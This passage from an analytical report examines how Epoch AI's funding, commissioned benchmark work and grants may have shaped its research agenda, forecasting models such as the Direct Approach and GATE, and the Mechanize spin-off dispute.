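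Disclosure doesn't remove the whole problem, because Epoch measures the companies that pay it, and some of them hire it again. After the original benchmark, OpenAI bought Tier 4, the audit and a "verifier" for another set of mathematics problems. An organisation that hopes for more work from a client has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if the client never asks for favourable treatment.

Epoch defends its commissioned work by saying that it subsidises public research and shows Epoch which questions matter to decision-makers. Some commenters agreed that taking money from AI companies is fine if it is publicly disclosed. Good benchmarks are also expensive, and the host of Epoch's podcast spoke of spending "millions of dollars" to build them.

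Client fees also make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but only slightly, because they were a small part of what Epoch raised through 2025. Relying on AI companies for that independence is awkward, because Epoch tests their products.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, funded the pilot of Epoch's next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which uses questions that no mathematician has solved. The verifier that OpenAI paid for in 2026 is for the same benchmark.

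## Did the funding shape Epoch AI's research?

Donors' money clearly affected how much research Epoch did, and a few earmarked grants paid for particular projects. There is little sign that funders changed Epoch's conclusions. It is harder to tell whether they influenced which questions it studied, because its early forecasting work took up problems that researchers at Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, were already working on.

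### What did more money buy?

Epoch AI had 13 staff at the end of its first year, which it counted as the equivalent of 9 full-time employees. In 2025 it had 21 full-time staff, more than twice the earlier full-time equivalent.

Most of that growth seems to have come in 2024. Epoch AI reported that it made 10 new hires that year and grew by 77%, which fits an increase from 13 staff to 23. If so, Epoch had no more staff at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, even though its spending rose by 70%. Full-year salaries for people hired during 2024 would explain part of the increase. Benchmarks probably explain some of the rest, since they are expensive to build and run.

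Epoch's output changed more than its size did.

| Year | Longer work | Data Insights | Newsletter issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19 papers, reports, databases and dashboards | None listed | None listed |
| 2024 | 20 "major releases" | 14 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 14 reports and papers | 38 | 40 |

Epoch reported a 30% fall in reports and papers in 2025, but that figure probably exaggerates the change. It matches a fall from the 20 major releases of 2024. That count included a benchmark and a data hub, whereas in 2025 Epoch counted its four new data explorers (online tools for browsing its datasets) separately.

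Still, Epoch AI did shift towards data and short pieces, which it said was because its readers are busy and the industry moves fast. It had announced plans for weekly Data Insights in its report on 2024, before Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million grant of April 2025. That grant was for general support, so Epoch could have spent it on long papers. Readers also seem to have liked the change, as the website had 987,000 active users in 2025, up from 229,000.

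Audience therefore explains the shorter work better than funding does, though the two are hard to separate completely. Epoch publishes its numbers of visitors, followers and press mentions in the same reports where it asks for donations, and a weekly chart probably raises those numbers faster than a long paper does. Two clients, the AI Index and ARIA, also paid for Data Insights directly. This doesn't show that any donor asked for shorter work, but Epoch had financial reasons to produce it.

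### What did the earmarked grants produce?

Most earmarked grants with a known purpose paid for work that Epoch had already begun.

| Grant | Purpose | Had Epoch already started? |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023, $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" | Unclear |
| Sentinel Bio, 2024 and 2025, $165,000 | Tracking biological AI models | Yes, with a 2023 report |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2025, $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark | Apparently only a proposal |
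| Open Philanthropy, 2025, $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath | Yes |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026, $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker | Yes, in 2025 |

The worldview grant is the most likely of these to reflect the funder's own agenda, since it was for work on the big questions behind Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and did not name a project. Several of Epoch's 2023 publications would fit the grant's purpose, including a review of whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, but neither organisation's grant listing links the money to any of them.

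Epoch AI had already chosen to study AI models trained on biological data when Sentinel Bio made its first grant in 2024. In 2023, Epoch had found that one protein model exceeded the computing threshold at which a US executive order required developers to report. Sentinel Bio received a short private report on its own strategic questions, and Epoch released the underlying data publicly.

Aschenbrenner wrote on Manifund that he made the gift because he wanted benchmarks that would help forecast artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and especially AI that can automate AI research. He hoped that credible tests would inform policymakers and help start "important policy efforts". He also noted that the pilot might fail, and that Epoch had other funding but none for this project.

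Epoch has not said which benchmark Aschenbrenner paid for. In June 2025, it mentioned pilots on software engineering and remote work, and his money could have gone to either. He had already used Epoch's research in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series about the future of AI.

Epoch describes the $70,000 for FrontierMath only as "benchmark improvements", without saying what changed. OpenAI owned the benchmark's original 300 problems, so the charitable grant may have paid to improve OpenAI's property.

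The data center grant is much larger and easier to follow. Epoch began using satellite images and building permits to track large AI data centers in 2025. Coefficient Giving made its grant for the tracker in March 2026, two months after Epoch appealed for money to expand it. The grant increased the budget of a project Epoch had already started, and it may well have affected what Epoch did next.

### Whose questions was Epoch answering?

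Epoch was close to Open Philanthropy's researchers from the start. In *Announcing Epoch*, the founders described their work as a "close collaboration" with other organisations, including Open Philanthropy, where their adviser Tom Davidson worked. They considered the timing of transformative AI a core question for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. Two of Epoch's first publications explained forecasting models from Open Philanthropy, one by Ajeya Cotra and one by Davidson.

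Epoch also built the interactive version of a later model by Davidson of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Users estimate how much computing power it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20% of them. Other inputs cover spending, chips and algorithms. In the simulation, automation raises economic output and speeds up research, which leads to better AI and more automation. The main result is the number of years AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%.

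In 2023, Epoch published the Direct Approach, which proposed a different method for part of a model that Cotra had developed at Epoch's funder.

Cotra had estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI by analogy with biology. Her "biological anchors" included the computation performed by a human brain and by the whole of evolution. Epoch's Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replaced these anchors with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of training language models:

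L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error when it predicts text, N is its size and D is the amount of text used in training. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants fitted to data. As N and D grow, L falls towards E, and the model's writing becomes harder to tell from a person's.

The next step converts the remaining gap between L and E into the amount of text a judge must read to be confident that a machine wrote it. The smaller the gap, the more text the judge needs. Epoch assumed a typical scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Its median guess was that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. An AI that could fool an ideal judge for about 105 tokens could therefore fool people for a whole paper. The scaling law then gives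 the computing power needed to train such a model.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* compares the computing power needed for transformative AI with the amount a developer could afford in each future year. That amount depends on spending, the price of chips and progress in algorithms. The program runs the comparison many times with different values and counts how often the developer has enough. Epoch's later default inputs gave a 57% chance that transformative AI would be possible by 2030, with a median year of 2029. An earlier set of inputs put the median at 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

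Epoch said these results were extrapolations and didn't represent its authors' overall views. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, warned against taking the exact numbers very seriously. He treated the method as an upper bound because an AI could do useful scientific work without imitating a scientist perfectly.

The Direct Approach partly departed from Cotra's method. It replaced her way of estimating how much computing power is needed but kept her general structure, in which the forecast depends on when someone can afford that much. Epoch called Cotra's model the most similar to its own. Sevilla told AXRP that her estimate for evolution still influenced his thinking about the upper end of the range.

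Some of the forecast's inputs came from polls of Epoch's own staff, and Epoch described the input about human judges as perhaps the most subjective of all. Changing such guesses can move the forecast by years, so a funder's assumptions could have affected the results without anyone giving an instruction. Carl Shulman, an Epoch donor, was one of three outsiders who commented on a draft. There is no indication of what he said or whether Epoch changed anything in response.

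During 2023, Epoch was developing its next large model, which would again build on Davidson's takeoff model and treat investment more realistically. It released this model of AI and economic growth in 2025 as GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model). GATE takes assumptions about AI development and the economy and simulates how investment in chips and research leads to automation, higher output and more investment. In Epoch's illustrations, growth becomes explosive and more than a fifth of output goes back into AI. Epoch said the model still needed calibrating with real data before it could produce realistic predictions.

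Open Philanthropy's researchers therefore had a lasting effect on Epoch's forecasting agenda. In the 2024 interview, Sevilla said that Epoch was "constantly thinking about" when AI would reach different levels of automation and how fast the transition would be. Davidson's takeoff model addresses a similar question. Epoch also wrote a 2023 paper with Open Philanthropy and the University of California, Berkeley, on improving AI models without expensive retraining.

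But the grants didn't necessarily create the interest. Sevilla said he started Epoch because, as a doctoral student in AI, he was frustrated that nobody had systematically analysed the trends behind the technology. Epoch's founders published their first dataset on computing power before Epoch received its first grant. Much of Epoch's data work, which now makes up a larger part of its output, grew out of that project and owes less to Open Philanthropy's forecasting models.

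### The funder also uses the results

Luke Muehlhauser, who manages Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, said in a testimonial for Epoch AI that AI timelines were a "key crux" for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking strategy. Coefficient Giving was updating its analysis of those timelines, and he said Epoch's reports had often supplied estimates for the analysis's parameters.

This gives the funder a good reason to want accurate numbers. If it pushed Epoch towards a convenient answer, it would be misleading itself.

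Epoch also has a financial incentive to conclude that powerful AI is close. That conclusion would strengthen the case for increasing the AI budget that pays for Epoch's work, and Epoch would be one of the groups likely to benefit. No evidence suggests that its researchers shaded their estimates for this reason, and some have publicly argued for fairly long timelines. The incentive is still a reason for Coefficient Giving to check important figures against other sources.

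### The case against influence

Almost all of Open Philanthropy's money through 2025 was general support, so Epoch didn't need approval for each project. Epoch also says it does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations. For example, it will estimate how many developers a proposed rule would cover, but won't say whether a government should adopt it. This makes it harder for a donor to use Epoch to promote a policy, though the choice of what to measure can still help one side of a debate.

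In a testimonial in Epoch's report, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI says that people in Washington policy circles don't see Epoch as having "motivated reasoning". Epoch chose which testimonials to print, so this is weak evidence. The views of Epoch's staff are stronger evidence, because some staff members clearly disagreed with opinions common among its funders.

Sevilla wrote in April 2025 that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had since become more skeptical of those risks. He supported faster AI development so that people alive today, including his older relatives, could benefit. He stressed that these were his own views and that Epoch's staff disagreed with one another.

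### The dispute over Mechanize

That disagreement became a public argument in April 2025, when Besiroglu, Barnett and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize, a startup that would build training data, tests and simulated workplaces for AI. It aimed to automate the entire economy as soon as possible. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for FrontierMath's pilot.

Many people who worry about AI were angry. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor in a post quoted in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025). *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger thezvi, collected more measured criticism from others. Anthony Aguirre praised the founders' work at Epoch but thought automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people. Richard Ngo found it "particularly jarring" that people who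 had worked on AI evaluations were using their work on public goods to speed AI up.

Critics complained that donors had paid these researchers to make AI safer, and that the researchers were now using what they had learned to make it less safe. Ben Landau-Taylor made the same complaint in a joke about a neighbour who kept getting new AI safety nonprofits from Open Philanthropy because AI startups kept eating them.

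Another critic made a more careful version of the argument. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. Donors might have given because they thought Epoch shared their concerns, and Epoch might have spent some of the money after its views changed. The critic didn't claim this had happened, but thought an organisation in that position might owe donors a refund.

Barnett replied that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had no such condition. He said Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic answered that the word "meaningful" was open to broad interpretation. Barnett also rejected the idea that employees must permanently follow the views of the philanthropists who once paid for their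 work.

Others doubted that the founders had misled anyone. Tao Lin, who had talked with them over several years, wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI development. He didn't feel betrayed. Oliver Habryka disagreed and pointed to Epoch's public statements, including one from three months earlier in which Sevilla said he took AI risks seriously.

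In June, Epoch AI wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize. It said that incubating companies was not its purpose, and that it was natural for staff with different beliefs to move on. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Epoch said it might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

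Barnett's argument about the grants is stronger than his critics'. Open Philanthropy described its main grants as general support for research on AI trends, and Epoch produced that research. The published grant descriptions contain no promise to slow AI down. The critics have a stronger point about trust, because the founders had gained knowledge and a reputation in a community that would probably have helped them less if it had expected them to start this company.

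The dispute is also fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not require Epoch's staff to agree with it. The founders expected that AI that can do any remote job would arrive only around 2040 to 2045, and they doubted that automating AI research would cause a sudden explosion in progress. Besiroglu and Barnett had held senior or prominent research roles at Epoch while disagreeing with many AI safety donors. Epoch also kept its main funder after the dispute. It dates Open Philanthropy's $8.5 million grant to the same month as the announcement, and Coefficient Giving gave far more in 2026.

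### Steering or selection?

A funder that steers research can look much like one that selects a group it already agrees with. In both cases, the two organisations are interested in the same questions, their staff are in contact, and the grants continue.

Donors' own explanations mostly suggest that they chose to fund Epoch because they already valued its research. Aschenbrenner praised Epoch's earlier work before funding something new. In Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, another donor described finding what looked like an error in Epoch's work, then being persuaded by a newsletter issue that defended the method.

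Private documents would give better evidence of whether funders steered Epoch's research or chose to support work it already planned. Steering would be more likely if Epoch had rewritten its research plans after talking to a funder, dropped projects that a funder disliked, or changed its conclusions after a funder's staff read a draft. If Epoch's original proposals already contained the projects it later carried out, selection would be the better explanation.

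Funding could also have influenced what Epoch decided not to publish. In June 2022, a commenter on *Announcing Epoch* (2022) worried that Epoch's analyses might encourage companies to build larger models. Sevilla replied that any staff member could object to a planned paper or blog post, which would lead to a discussion. That policy could keep harmful information private, but it also means that outsiders couldn't see whether funding had influenced what Epoch withheld.

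The proposal for the $188,558 worldview grant would probably be the most useful document, because it could show whether Epoch or Open Philanthropy chose the questions.
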